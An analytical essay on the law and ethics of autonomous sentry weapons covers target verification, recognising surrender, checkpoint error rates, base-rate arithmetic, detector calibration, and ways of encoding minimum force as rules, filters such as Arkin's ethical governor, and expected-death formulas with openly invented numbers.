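### Verifying a target nobody has seen yet

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides this duty into four tasks. The attacker gathers information about a person or object, assesses how reliable the information is, decides whether the law allows an attack, and confirms that he is about to strike the same person or object he checked. The last task can fail even when the others succeed, for example if one man walks behind a wall and another comes out. Norway's manual requires soldiers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him, and an autonomous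 sentry's software would have to do the same.

When a commander switches on an autonomous sentry weapon, he can decide that enemy soldiers who have not surrendered are lawful targets, but he cannot check whether a person who arrives later is one of them. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty to check targets at activation, which is when the ICRC would have the commander make all the legal judgements. Sari argues that if machines could never make any part of those judgements, every weapon that selects its own targets would be unlawful. Some scholars accept that result, but neither the ICRC nor most states do.

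Sari thinks Article 57, which contains the duty, does not require people to do the work. A system that holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level is applying the rule on doubt, though it remains open whether a reasonable commander would accept that level. Damian Copeland, a lawyer whom Sari cites, partly disagrees. He thinks words such as "recognise" and "doubt" clearly imply human thought, so a state may insist that people perform these tasks or control them directly.

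The ICRC proposes restricting where and when a weapon operates, and what kinds of target it can strike, so tightly that only lawful strikes are possible. This may work for a munition that targets military radars in empty desert. On a road that civilians use, such restrictions amount to the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants.

Sari illustrates the technical difficulty with two Israeli munitions. The Harpy circles over an area and dives on any radar whose signal matches its library of hostile air-defence systems. That signal is also what makes the radar a target. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, recognises a type of target from learned visual features. These are only proxies for the legally relevant facts, so the bomb's reliability depends on how closely the features track those facts. The problem is worse for a sentry that watches for people, because nothing about a man's outline makes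 him an enemy soldier. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a hypothetical drone sent into an enemy headquarters mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

Sari allows for full delegation, but his argument would keep a person involved at many posts. If people can verify a target more reliably than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible to verify it requires their help, unless the drawbacks of the delay outweigh the benefit. If the man is walking towards the post, a soldier has time to look at the robot's camera picture, so this precaution seems feasible, but it may not be if he is running.

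### Recognising surrender

*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow 2015) argues that even if machines could tell military targets from civilian ones, they would struggle to recognise surrender. To spare a soldier who gives up, software must detect that he has dropped his weapon, left cover and put up his hands. The signals also vary between countries and types of unit. The ICRC reports that Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC adds that a soldier laying down a rifle and one about to shoulder it may look alike in sensor data.

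Sparrow argues that recognising surrender depends on recognising intentions. The soldier must intend to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, intend the enemy to see this, and intend his signal to be so plain that missing it would be negligent. Soldiers sometimes pretend to surrender to gain an advantage, which is unlawful and a form of perfidy. If a robot spares everyone with raised hands, enemies can raise them until it moves on and then start shooting again. If its software is designed to fire because of a suspected earlier trick, it must correctly identify both the earlier surrender and the next one as false.

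Wood points out that only a clearly expressed surrender counts in law, which is a good answer to the worry about hidden intentions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* adds that the recognised gestures of surrender come with actions, such as laying down arms, that leave a soldier unable to fight, and software can look for those actions. This helps less when a soldier's gesture is clear to anyone nearby but does not show clearly on a thermal camera at night. Sparrow's doubts about machine perception are less convincing now because computer vision has improved greatly since 2015, but better cameras do not settle what a white flag means.

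Sparrow describes three possible standards for how often a machine may misjudge whether a person is a threat, and does not choose between them. A robot might have to be as accurate as soldiers actually are, including the careless ones; as accurate as soldiers who make every reasonable effort; or nearly perfect, on the grounds that a person who has surrendered has a right never to be attacked. Arkin defends the first standard. The second fits the law best, because the test in Article 41 is what the attacker *should* have recognised.

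Sparrow also examines ways around the problem:

- A human could approve each attack. The robot would have to ask every time, because it might not notice that anyone was surrendering, and it could not fight when the enemy jammed its link.
- The robot could fire only at people who are shooting. Enemies would then stop shooting whenever it came near, which they may lawfully do.
- It could carry only less-lethal weapons, but a soldier who has surrendered has a right not to be hit with those either.
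- Soldiers could carry radio beacons that signal surrender. Armies might fit them to ships and tanks, but insurgents are unlikely to have them, and a soldier who lost his could not surrender.
- Armies could keep such weapons to settings where surrender is easy to recognise. A tank crew, for instance, typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and stands on top.

Sparrow thinks the last of these is the most promising. It would exclude the sentry, because Sparrow considers infantry and irregular fighters in towns or jungle the hardest case.

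Much depends on how long the weapon operates unsupervised. If a ship surrenders while a torpedo is already running towards it, Sparrow regards its destruction as a tragedy but not a crime, because whoever fired had checked the target. He describes such a weapon as being on a tight leash. A weapon on a long leash searches or waits for hours or days, and no human has checked whether the particular person it strikes has surrendered. The sentry is on a very long leash in this sense, even though it never leaves its place.

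Long-leash weapons may also violate the ban on fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors. Their user does not want to kill people who surrender, but Sparrow asks whether the ban requires the user to protect the chance to surrender or only forbids denying it deliberately. The ICRC thinks that weapons which cannot recognise surrender or incapacity may breach the ban, particularly if an army uses them in swarms.

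Umbrello and Wood (2021) suggest in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that as machines become far more capable than soldiers, the soldiers facing them may already be "in the power" of the enemy, and so protected without making any gesture of surrender. Each type of machine would need its own standard for when that happens. Their argument depends on the broad reading of Article 41 that Goodman supports and Corn and colleagues reject. Even on that reading, a man with a rifle within range of the post is not helpless merely because the robot is better armed, since he can still shoot the soldiers behind it.

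### Surrenders to drones and ground robots in Ukraine

A machine may recognise a surrender and still have no way to take a prisoner. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* divides surrender into the attempt, the processing and the completed surrender. A sentry robot by itself can respond only to the attempt. If no soldiers come to take the surrendering fighter prisoner, Sparrow thinks he would be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Sparrow fears that armies would then treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

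In Ukraine, operators have used drones to guide surrendering soldiers. In late 2022 the Ukrainian military published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone. The Wall Street Journal reported that a Russian soldier, Ruslan Anitin, did so near Bakhmut in May 2023. Under attack in a trench, he gestured to a Ukrainian quadcopter that he wanted to give up. Its pilots dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to the Ukrainian lines.

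In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region without sending in infantry. By the brigade's own account, which is the only basis for the claim, drones and ground robots carrying explosives struck a Russian position. When another robot approached, the soldiers inside held up a sign saying that they wanted to surrender, and drones then led them to Ukrainian troops.

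People controlled the machines remotely in both cases. A pilot watching a video feed understood Anitin's gestures and decided not to attack him, so the episode is not evidence that software can recognise surrender. It shows, however, that a soldier can make himself understood through a camera and that an army can take him prisoner without one of its own soldiers beside him. Such stories also don't show how often operators missed a surrender, because armies publish the successes.

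### How well soldiers judge

People also make these judgements badly. Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* compares the ability of autonomous weapons and human soldiers to comply with the law. For the sentry, the closest human comparison is soldiers at checkpoints. In March 2010 the New York Times reported that American and NATO troops in Afghanistan had killed 30 people and wounded 80 in shootings from convoys and at checkpoints since the previous summer. General McChrystal told his troops, "We have shot an amazing number of people," and military officials said none of the victims had turned out to be a danger.

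The record of such shootings in Iraq is larger. Using leaked US military reports, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted some 830 people killed in them between 2004 and 2009, about 680 of them civilians. Soldiers had reason to fear attack. On 29 March 2003 a suicide bomber in a taxi killed four American soldiers at a checkpoint near Najaf. Two days later, soldiers in the same region fired on a van that did not stop, killing seven women and children, according to the US military.

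These figures are not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody counted all the cars that passed, and when a driver was a bomber, the army may have recorded the incident as an attack rather than a checkpoint shooting. To compare a robot's accuracy with a soldier's, a tester would therefore have to stage the same approaches for both. The figures do show that most of the people soldiers shot on suspicion were harmless, so a robot could be more accurate than the soldiers and still shoot mostly harmless people.

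### What an alarm means

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 500 people who approach the post is an attacker, and that the sentry's detector raises an alarm for 95 per cent of attackers and stays silent for 95 per cent of everyone else.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people who approach, 20 are attackers. The detector raises an alarm for 19 of the attackers and for 5 per cent of the other 9,980 people, or 499. Of the 518 people who set off an alarm, 3.7 per cent are attackers. A commander who hears that the detector is "95 per cent accurate" may easily take an alarm to mean a 95 per cent chance of attack.

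The same calculation is easier to extend in the form of odds:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × (how often attackers produce the evidence ÷ how often other people do)

The odds that the man is an attacker start at 1 to 499. The alarm is 19 times more likely to go off for an attacker than for a non-attacker (0.95 ÷ 0.05), so an alarm raises the odds to 19 to 499. If the man then ignores a warning, the new odds depend on how much more likely an attacker is than a non-attacker to ignore one.

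| What the robot has observed | Attackers to others | Chance that he is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| He is approaching | 1 to 499 | 0.2% |
| The detector raises an alarm | 19 to 499 | 3.7% |
| He also ignores a warning, three times likelier from an attacker | 57 to 499 | about 10% |
| He also ignores a warning, ten times likelier from an attacker | 190 to 499 | about 28% |

Even in the last row, he is probably harmless. A 28 per cent chance would fail Norway's test, and a 72 per cent chance that he is harmless is substantial doubt on any ordinary reading. (The legal tests concern lawful targets, not attackers, so an enemy uniform would change the answer even if he meant no harm.)

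Catching more attackers would barely raise the chance that a person who sets off an alarm is an attacker. If the detector caught every attacker but raised false alarms for 5 per cent of other people, that chance would be 3.9 per cent. If it caught 95 per cent of attackers but raised false alarms for 1 in 1,000 other people, the chance would be about 66 per cent. Reviewers should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate separately and find out which people the testers measured it on.

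What an alarm means depends on the setting as much as on the detector. On a front line where 1 in 5 people approaching is an attacker, an alarm from the original detector would mean an 83 per cent chance of attack. After a ceasefire, the same alarm might mean a chance of 3.7 per cent or less. The detector cannot tell from the person approaching how common attackers are in that setting, so someone has to supply that information.

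### Why people ignore warnings

Nobody knows how much an ignored warning should multiply the odds that a person is an attacker. The multiplier is the share of attackers who ignore the warning divided by the share of harmless people who do, and both shares depend on the place and the warning. If 90 per cent of attackers and 30 per cent of harmless people ignore it, the multiplier is three. If only 9 per cent of harmless people ignore it, the multiplier is ten.

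Harmless people may fail to obey a warning for many reasons. Some are deaf, and others don't understand the language or cannot make out a loudspeaker in the wind. A person who panics may freeze or run the wrong way. Someone who has never heard a machine give orders may not realise that the warning is meant for them, and a surrendering soldier may think that he has to come closer. These cases limit how strongly a failure to obey indicates a threat. If 5 per cent of harmless people cannot hear the warning, a failure to obey it can multiply the odds that a person is an attacker by at most 20, even if every attacker ignores it and every other harmless person obeys.

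Attackers may also stop when told to. A man with a hidden grenade may well raise his hands, because obeying is the best way to get closer. If enough attackers do that, ignoring a warning becomes weak evidence that someone is an attacker, and if attackers obey more often than innocent people do, ignoring it is evidence of innocence.

Repeating a warning adds less evidence of a threat than it seems to. Two ignored warnings, each with a multiplier of three, give a combined multiplier of nine only if the second response is independent of the first. A deaf man who does not hear the first shout will not hear later ones either. A flashing lamp or a gesture adds more evidence because it can distinguish people who could not hear from people who chose not to stop. If the detector's software already treats walking fast and straight towards the post as suspicious, a rule that counts the same behaviour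 again when someone ignores the warning will also overstate the danger.

Armies could reduce this uncertainty by recording what happens at real posts, including every person who ignored a warning and proved harmless. They could also run trials in which volunteers do not expect the warning. Until they have such data, it is more honest to give the chance of attack as a range, here roughly 10 to 28 per cent, than as a single figure.

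### When the machine's confidence is wrong

Most recognition software reports a confidence with each answer. The confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the software is right when it reports that confidence. If the robot's software gives each of 100 people an 80 per cent chance of being an attacker, about 80 of them should be attackers. A detector can be accurate but badly calibrated, for example if it is right 95 per cent of the time but always reports 99.9 per cent confidence.

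To check calibration, engineers group past predictions by confidence and count how many in each group were correct. An autonomous sentry would probably encounter too few attackers for this check. If 1 in 500 approaches is an attack, ten thousand approaches would include only about 20 attacks, too few to tell whether predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are correct 80 per cent of the time or 60. Engineers would have to use staged attacks, in which soldiers act as their instructors imagine an enemy would, and real attackers may behave differently.

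The rarity of attackers causes another error. Engineers often train a detector on roughly equal numbers of attackers and harmless people, to give it enough examples of both. Among those examples, an alarm from the sentry's detector would mean a 95 per cent chance of attack, and the software might report that figure. At the post, where attackers are 1 in 500, the same alarm means only a 3.7 per cent chance. The detector can make this mistake even in perfect visibility, with people who look exactly like those in its training data.

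A neural network's confidence is less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. The network computes it from patterns learned in training, and an ordinary network has no separate measure of how much a new image differs from its training images. Frost on the lens, local winter clothing or a man carrying a child on his shoulders may produce a wrong answer with high confidence. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures that were progressively blurred and distorted. Both accuracy and calibration deteriorated, and corrections that had worked on clean images stopped working well. Combining several separately trained networks reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

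Recent evidence from language models also suggests that a system's confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right, though such models differ greatly from a sentry's sensors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) tested leading models on very hard academic questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. The models got most answers wrong but were still confident, with calibration errors above 70 per cent. Newer models answer many more of the questions correctly, but this does not show that they know when they are wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025), attributes part of the problem to tests that reward guessing by giving no credit for admitting uncertainty. An army that scores a detector only on correct identifications would similarly encourage its engineers to build one that guesses.

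There is little public evidence on how well the weapons themselves are calibrated. The ICRC argues in its position paper, updated in 2026, that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime because enemies hack, spoof and deceive them. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* objects to treating reliability as a simple measure, since it depends on the setting and on who uses the weapon. This argument is meant to defend autonomous weapons against sweeping criticism, but it also counts against any manufacturer who gives reliability as a single percentage.

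Engineers can add a separate check that flags images unlike the training data. Such checks also miss things. An attacker in ordinary clothes on a clear night, for example, would closely resemble the training data. A reviewer can ask for calibration results broken down by weather, light, distance and clothing, and treat the reported confidence as unproven in any combination that nobody has tested. If the testers worked only on dry summer nights, the robot may report the same 28 per cent in fog, and the commander cannot tell from the number that it is no longer reliable.

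## Writing minimum force as a rule a machine can follow

Somebody has to specify how the robot should act on a 28 per cent chance that the man is an attacker. Programmers could turn minimum force into a fixed sequence of steps, a filter that blocks forbidden actions, or a calculation of which action would lead to the fewest deaths. They could also train a model on human decisions or give it instructions in words. A real weapon might combine several of these methods.

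### A fixed ladder

The simplest version attaches a distance to each step of the escalation of force that soldiers already use. The commander might set the robot to shine its lamp and call out when a man comes within 100 metres of the post, use its less-lethal weapon at 60 metres, where the robot stands, and fire its gun at 30 metres. A man walking at 1.4 metres a second has 29 seconds between the warning and the less-lethal weapon, and another 21 before the robot shoots. If he runs at six metres a second, those times fall to seven and five seconds.

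Anyone can read a minimum-force rule written as explicit steps, and testers can try every step. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (Hagos and Rawat, 2024) contrasts rule-based systems, whose decisions people can usually trace, with neural networks, which it describes as black boxes.

But the ladder doesn't account for how likely an attack is. A deaf man who walks past the lamp and survives the stun gets shot at 30 metres for disobedience, which the policing standard forbids. A man who raises a rifle at 90 metres gets only a flash of the lamp. So the programmer adds exceptions one by one, for a raised rifle, raised hands, and a wounded man who is crawling.

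Programmers can write exceptions to a rule once somebody has listed them. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) describes L4, a programming language for legal texts with keywords that specify which rules override others. Reasoning is defeasible if a further fact can overturn its conclusion. For example, a rule protecting people with raised hands could override the order to fire at 30 metres, and another rule could override that protection if the man is holding a detonator.

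Without such priorities, rules can deadlock. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) cites Speedy, a robot in an Isaac Asimov story, which gets stuck in a loop because its orders send it towards a source of fuel while the danger there drives it back. A sentry robot ordered to stop everyone but forbidden to hit anyone with raised hands might similarly keep repeating its warning while a man with his hands up walked into the post.

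### A filter that blocks forbidden actions

Arkin proposed leaving the choice of action to other software and checking it before the weapon fires. Around 2009 his laboratory built a prototype of this check, which he called an ethical governor, and tried it in simulation on an unmanned aircraft. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and works as follows:

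1. The control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". The design also calls for a minimum certainty of identification, which people set before the mission.
3. It checks the prohibitions, which programmers have taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack.
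4. It checks the obligations, which come from the orders for the mission. Unless at least one of them requires the attack, it blocks the attack, even a lawful one.
5. It takes the most effective weapon and searches for a firing position that would neutralise the target with the least damage. If the damage would still be too great for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon. It blocks the attack if no weapon will do.
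6. After a block, the aircraft resumes its mission, and the governor reports which constraint caused the block.

In one simulation, the aircraft detected enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was passing between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a position from which a bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

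One strength of the design is that the aircraft carries out a lawful attack only if the attack is among the mission's obligations. Another is that staff can change the rules of engagement for one mission without changing the constraints taken from the law, which need permission from two people to change. The system also reports what caused a block, so an investigator can review it. In an interview with Robohub, a robotics news site, Arkin said that the logic need not be deep because so much is explicit in many cases. This is true of a cemetery, because someone can mark its boundaries on a map.

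The governor depends on outside input to establish military necessity. Its program runs only while "military necessity exists", and both that condition and a score from 1 to 5 for the target's importance have to be supplied to it. The score determines how much collateral damage is acceptable. In the prototype's table, a strike that causes none is permissible at every score, so the table gives no protection to a lone enemy fighter with no civilians near him. The governor also tries the most effective weapon first and moves down only if the damage would be too great, whereas Pictet's formula starts with the least harm and moves from capture to wounding to killing.

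A filter also doesn't select gentler options for the sentry. If it blocks a shot at the man walking towards the post, another part of the system has to make the robot warn or stun him. A programmer could prohibit using the gun whenever the less-lethal weapon would be enough, but somebody would still have to define when it is enough.

A later proposal has a similar gap. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) describes a targeting system in which neural networks may interpret the situation and predict what each possible attack would do, but explicit rules apply the legal tests, so that people can check them. Software scores the predicted outcomes for military advantage and harm to civilians, after learning from human annotators' ratings of many possible outcomes.

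If H is the expected harm to civilians and M the expected military advantage, the main legal tests are:

- Between targets that offer a similar M, attack the one with the lower H.
- Treat an attack as lawful only if H ÷ M is no higher than a set limit.
- Among the possible ways of attacking, choose the one with the lowest H ÷ M.

Kwik and colleagues call the last test harm minimisation, but it minimises the ratio of civilian harm to military advantage. Suppose one strike has an advantage of 10 and would kill two civilians, while a smaller strike has an advantage of 4 and would kill one. The ratios are 0.20 and 0.25, so the test selects the strike that kills more civilians. A commander might lawfully make that choice if the smaller strike would not achieve his purpose. If it would, the duty to minimise civilian harm favours the smaller strike.

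The framework contains no rule of minimum force towards fighters. For a fighter alone in the dark, H and every ratio are zero whichever weapon the robot uses, and Kwik and colleagues accept that users can skip these tests where no civilians are at risk. The system then ranks the remaining options by military advantage, and killing an enemy may well score higher than stunning him. It also checks for weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but ordinary rifle bullets would pass. The framework is also only a proposal, and Kwik and colleagues don't claim that anyone could build the whole system. They concede that telling combatants from civilians may remain very difficult.

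### Rule A: the least deadly option that works

To define "enough", the programmer can set a minimum chance of stopping an attacker. Under this rule, called Rule A, the software discards every option below that minimum and takes the least deadly of the rest. The rule uses two numbers for each option, its chance of stopping an attacker and its deadliness. The numbers below are invented.

| Option | Chance of stopping a real attacker | Chance of killing the person |
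|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.30 | 0 |
| Less-lethal weapon | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Gun | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Under Rule A, the machine uses the less-lethal weapon if the commander requires at least a 0.7 chance of stopping an attacker, and the gun if he requires 0.9. The threshold he sets depends partly on his view of the law. The ICRC's rule does not require soldiers to take extra risk, which suggests a threshold close to the gun's 0.95. The Israeli ruling may require them to take some, which suggests a lower threshold when the attacker is a civilian taking part in the fighting.

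Small errors can have large effects near the threshold. Suppose the commander requires a success probability of 0.7, and new tests put the less-lethal weapon at 0.69 instead of 0.70. The robot now uses the gun, and this one-point change raises the person's chance of dying from 1 to 80 per cent. Success rates for Tasers differed by much more than that between police departments, by about 25 percentage points.

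Rule A also assumes that the man is attacking. Suppose two in every thousand people who approach are attackers. With the threshold at 0.9, the robot would fire at all thousand and kill about 798 harmless people. With the threshold at 0.7, it would stun all of them and kill about ten. The ICRC's version of minimum force avoids this problem because it applies only to people whom soldiers may already attack. A reviewer should therefore accept Rule A only if a filter first establishes that the robot may attack the person.

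### Rule B: the fewest expected deaths

Rule B takes the chance of an attack into account. Suppose a successful attack kills three soldiers. For each option, the software calculates:

Expected deaths = 3p(1 − s) + wpd + (1 − p)d

The chance that the man is an attacker is p, which comes from the kind of estimate described in the previous section. The chance that the option stops an attacker is s, and the chance that it kills the man is d. So 3p(1 − s) is the expected number of soldiers killed because the option failed, wpd is the chance of killing an attacker, weighted by w, and (1 − p)d is the chance of killing a harmless person. The weight w sets how much an attacker's life counts compared with anyone else's.

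With w = 0, attackers' deaths are not counted. A warning then leads to 2.1p expected deaths, because 70 per cent of attackers carry on and each kills three soldiers. The less-lethal weapon leads to 0.9p + 0.01(1 − p), and the gun to 0.15p + 0.8(1 − p). The robot picks the option with the fewest expected deaths, so it warns when p is below about 0.8 per cent, uses the less-lethal weapon from there up to about 51 per cent, and uses the gun above that.

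With w = 1, an attacker's life counts as much as a soldier's, and the robot never kills, because even if an attack is certain, the expected number of deaths is 0.95 with the gun and 0.91 with the less-lethal weapon.

| Chance of attack | Warning | Less-lethal weapon | Gun, w = 0 | Gun, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (he is approaching) | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3.7% (alarm) | 0.078 | 0.043 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
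| 28% (alarm, and he ignored a warning) | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 83% (alarm on a front line) | 1.74 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.92 |

The figures for the less-lethal weapon are for w = 0, and they rise by less than 0.01 with w = 1. At the quiet post, the robot warns the man at 0.2 per cent and stuns him at 3.7 and 28 per cent, whatever the weight on an attacker's life. On the front line, that weight determines whether the robot kills him.

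If there are no soldiers behind the robot, the first part of the formula is zero. A warning then leads to no loss of life, and Rule B never selects more than a warning unless w = 0 and an attack is certain, in which case all the options tie. This matches Wood's argument that a machine with only itself to lose does not need to kill, but only because the formula gives the robot no value.

Rule B works better than Rule A when an attack is unlikely, but a robot following it can still break the law. With w = 0 and a 52 per cent chance of attack, the robot shoots a man who has a 48 per cent chance of being harmless. That is substantial doubt, so the shot would fail the British test even if it narrowly passed the Norwegian one. At 3.7 per cent, the robot stuns someone who is almost certainly harmless, and stunning him is probably an attack. A civilian keeps his protection even if attacking people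 like him would save more soldiers on average. Rule B therefore needs a legal filter applied first too, so that the robot chooses only among actions that the law allows against that person.

If the filter leaves only a warning for the man at 28 per cent, the expected number of deaths rises from 0.26 to 0.59, and nearly all of the additional expected deaths are among soldiers. A commander can reduce this increase by waking the soldiers, building a barrier or moving the post back, but the formula does not include those measures.

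### Who sets the weight

Between 0 and 1, the weight moves the point at which the robot starts to kill:

| Weight on an attacker's life (w) | Rule B uses the gun above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 51% |
| 0.25 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.75 | 83% |
| 1 | never |

The legal dispute over minimum force is partly about the value of w. Corn and colleagues hold that soldiers need not give any weight to the life of an enemy fighter who has not surrendered, which means w = 0. The ICRC's rule roughly corresponds to a weight just above zero, enough to favor the less lethal of two weapons that would stop him equally well, but too small to justify any extra risk to soldiers. With these invented numbers, the weapons are far from equal, so both positions allow the gun against a fighter who is certainly attacking. The Israeli ruling implies a higher but unspecified weight for civilians who take part in the fighting.

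A weight of 1 is probably stricter than even the law on policing, which does not require officers to show that a shot fired as a last resort is likely to save more lives than it takes.

None of these authorities gives a value for w, so somebody in the army, the ministry or the manufacturer has to choose one. A programmer who leaves the attacker's death out of the formula has chosen zero, perhaps without noticing. The formula also gives a soldier and a harmless stranger equal weight, which is another choice that is easy to miss. If the commander counts each soldier as two strangers, then with w = 0 the robot uses the gun above 34 per cent instead of 51, and so would kill people who are probably harmless.

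Technical facts can move the threshold just as far. With w = 0, the robot would use the gun above about 40 per cent if its less-lethal weapon were as effective as the Tasers in Indianapolis, and above about 63 per cent if it were as effective as those in El Paso. With w = 1, the robot spares every attacker when three soldiers are at risk, but kills above 79 per cent when four are. A reviewer therefore needs to see the inputs separately, because a threshold of 60 per cent could reflect a humane policy with a poor stun weapon or a harsh policy with a good one.

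### Examples and instructions in words

An army could train a model on human decisions instead of writing a formula. Officers would look at thousands of recorded or simulated approaches and mark what they would have done, and a neural network would learn to predict their choices. This method can capture judgements that nobody knows how to put into words, such as how to tell a drunk man's walk from a wounded man's. It can also combine many weak signs, which a ladder based on a few distances cannot do.

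The officers' disagreements about the law go into the training data along with their skill. Suppose 60 per cent of them would stun a certain man and 40 per cent would shoot him. A model that follows the majority will stun him every time, but if the army replaces some of the officers with harsher ones, it may shoot him every time. Choosing the officers therefore has much the same effect as setting w, even though nobody has set it. Kwik and colleagues' annotators would have a similar influence, although their ratings would at least pass through legal tests that people can read.

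Testers can partly recover the missing number by experiment. They could show the model the same approach with increasingly strong evidence of an attack, and record when it switches from the less-lethal weapon to the gun. If it switches at 69 per cent, and the other numbers are as in the sentry example, the model behaves as if w were 0.5. The result holds only for the situations they test, because the model may apply a different weight to a man in a robe, or to two men instead of one.

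Engineers can instead give a language model its instructions in ordinary words. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* uses the word "constitution" for a set of safety rules that engineers place at the start of a model's prompt. The paper proposes generating these rules from data on undesirable situations, in place of abstract laws like Asimov's, and introduces a benchmark called ASIMOV for this kind of safety. The research concerns robots among people in general, not weapons. The approach is attractive for a sentry because a capable model would know what a shepherd is, so a lieutenant could write that nobody may reach the post and that a lost shepherd must come to no harm.

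A rule written in ordinary words brings back the problem of exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) documents failures by leading language models on chains of exceptions in statutes, where one clause overrides another and a third restores the first. It describes this as the problem defeasible logic was designed to solve, which has returned in systems that replaced formal rules with statistical inference. Its remedy is to translate the chain into formal constraints and have a separate program evaluate them. Rules on force contain many such chains. For example, nobody may attack a civilian except while he is taking part in the fighting. If he surrenders, he is protected again, unless the surrender is a trick.

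A prompt also leaves the model to interpret terms that are hard to define. If the constitution tells it to use "no more force than necessary", the model still has to decide how much risk to the soldiers makes using the gun necessary, and nobody can directly see what threshold it used. Researchers have begun to measure legal and moral risk in language models' military decisions, as in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). The section on testing returns to conflict simulations with such models.

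### What resists encoding

"Necessary" and "feasible" would cause trouble in any of these encodings because they have what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" alone does not settle cases the rule's drafters did not have in mind, such as a child's scooter. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) explains that more drafting does not cure this because each definition or exception contains words that need definitions and exceptions of their own. In Hart's account, courts limit the problem by deciding cases, and later courts follow those decisions. *Metis AI* (2026) adds Wittgenstein's point that a community's continuing practice, not the text of a rule, fixes the rule's meaning in a new case.

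An army could imitate the courts by having its lawyers decide a few hundred hypothetical cases in which someone approaches the post, explain their decisions, and require the robot's software to match them. That would be more useful than another page of definitions. But the lawyers would be deciding from descriptions, and courts seldom review and correct individual shots fired at night.

An encoding of the word "feasible" can leave out much of what it covers. Kwik and colleagues note that when commanders judge which precautions are feasible, they may consider everything relevant, including the success of the operation. If a precaution would sacrifice too much military advantage, they may choose a more reasonable one. A program needs a number for "too much", but Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that human commanders do not quantify either advantage or harm.

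Formal methods can still check some of the reasoning. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), software can verify that a legal argument covers every required factor, in the right order and with valid links between the steps. Such software could prove that the sentry's program always checks for surrender before it evaluates whether to fire, but not that the man had surrendered or that killing him was necessary.

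Even a clearly worded rule may not cover a case that nobody listed. A man might walk towards the post carrying one of its wounded soldiers. A ladder would take him through the same steps as anyone else. A filter would stop the gun only if one of its prohibitions happened to apply, and Rule B would treat him like any other man with a certain chance of attacking. A learned model might recognise what he was doing, or it might react to the rifle slung over the wounded soldier's shoulder. Programmers can make the software hold fire in any unfamiliar case, but it first has to detect that the case is unfamiliar, and an attacker may deliberately create such a case.

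Rule B counts the harm of stunning a stranger only as a 1 per cent chance of death, although he may be badly hurt in a fall, and people in the town may stop using the road. No measurement can put these harms on the same scale as death, so the designers have to judge how they compare. Suppose they decide that stunning twenty harmless people is as bad as one death. With w = 0, the robot then stuns only when the chance of attack is above 4.8 per cent, instead of 0.8 per cent, so it warns the man who set off the alarm, whose chance of attacking is 3.7 per cent.

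Rule B also gives too little weight to waiting, because it compares only single actions. Under this rule, the robot immediately stuns the man with a 3.7 per cent chance of being an attacker, because stunning him leads to 0.043 expected deaths and a warning alone leads to 0.078. But the robot could warn him first and stun him only if he kept coming. On the invented numbers, 70 per cent of attackers would ignore the warning. Suppose that 10 per cent of harmless people would too. If the less-lethal weapon still worked as well a few seconds later, the expected deaths would fall to 0.024. Out of 1,000 people who set off the alarm, the robot would stun 96 harmless people instead of 963.

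Waiting is still the better choice in this example as long as the less-lethal weapon has more than about a 46 per cent chance of stopping an attacker after the delay. That may well be true if the attacker is walking, but perhaps not if he is running. Programmers can have the software compare whole sequences of actions, such as warning, watching for five seconds and then deciding. They would then need to know how attackers and harmless people respond at each stage, and there are hardly any data on that.

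### Is weighing the same as calculating?

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, criticizes what she calls algorithmic ethics, a way of arguing about killing that copies the form of a computer program, in her chapter of Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). One of her examples is the philosopher Eric Riesen's defense of autonomous weapons, which uses an if-then rule. If one person orders another to achieve a good goal, then, other things being equal, the person giving the order must choose means that do not expose the other to unnecessary risk, violate justice or make the world worse. Schwarz asks how anyone would measure whether the world had become worse. She argues that writers in this style assign the variables and weights according to their own priorities and leave them underspecified. In their calculations, they then concentrate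 on the risks to the people who kill and say little about the people killed.

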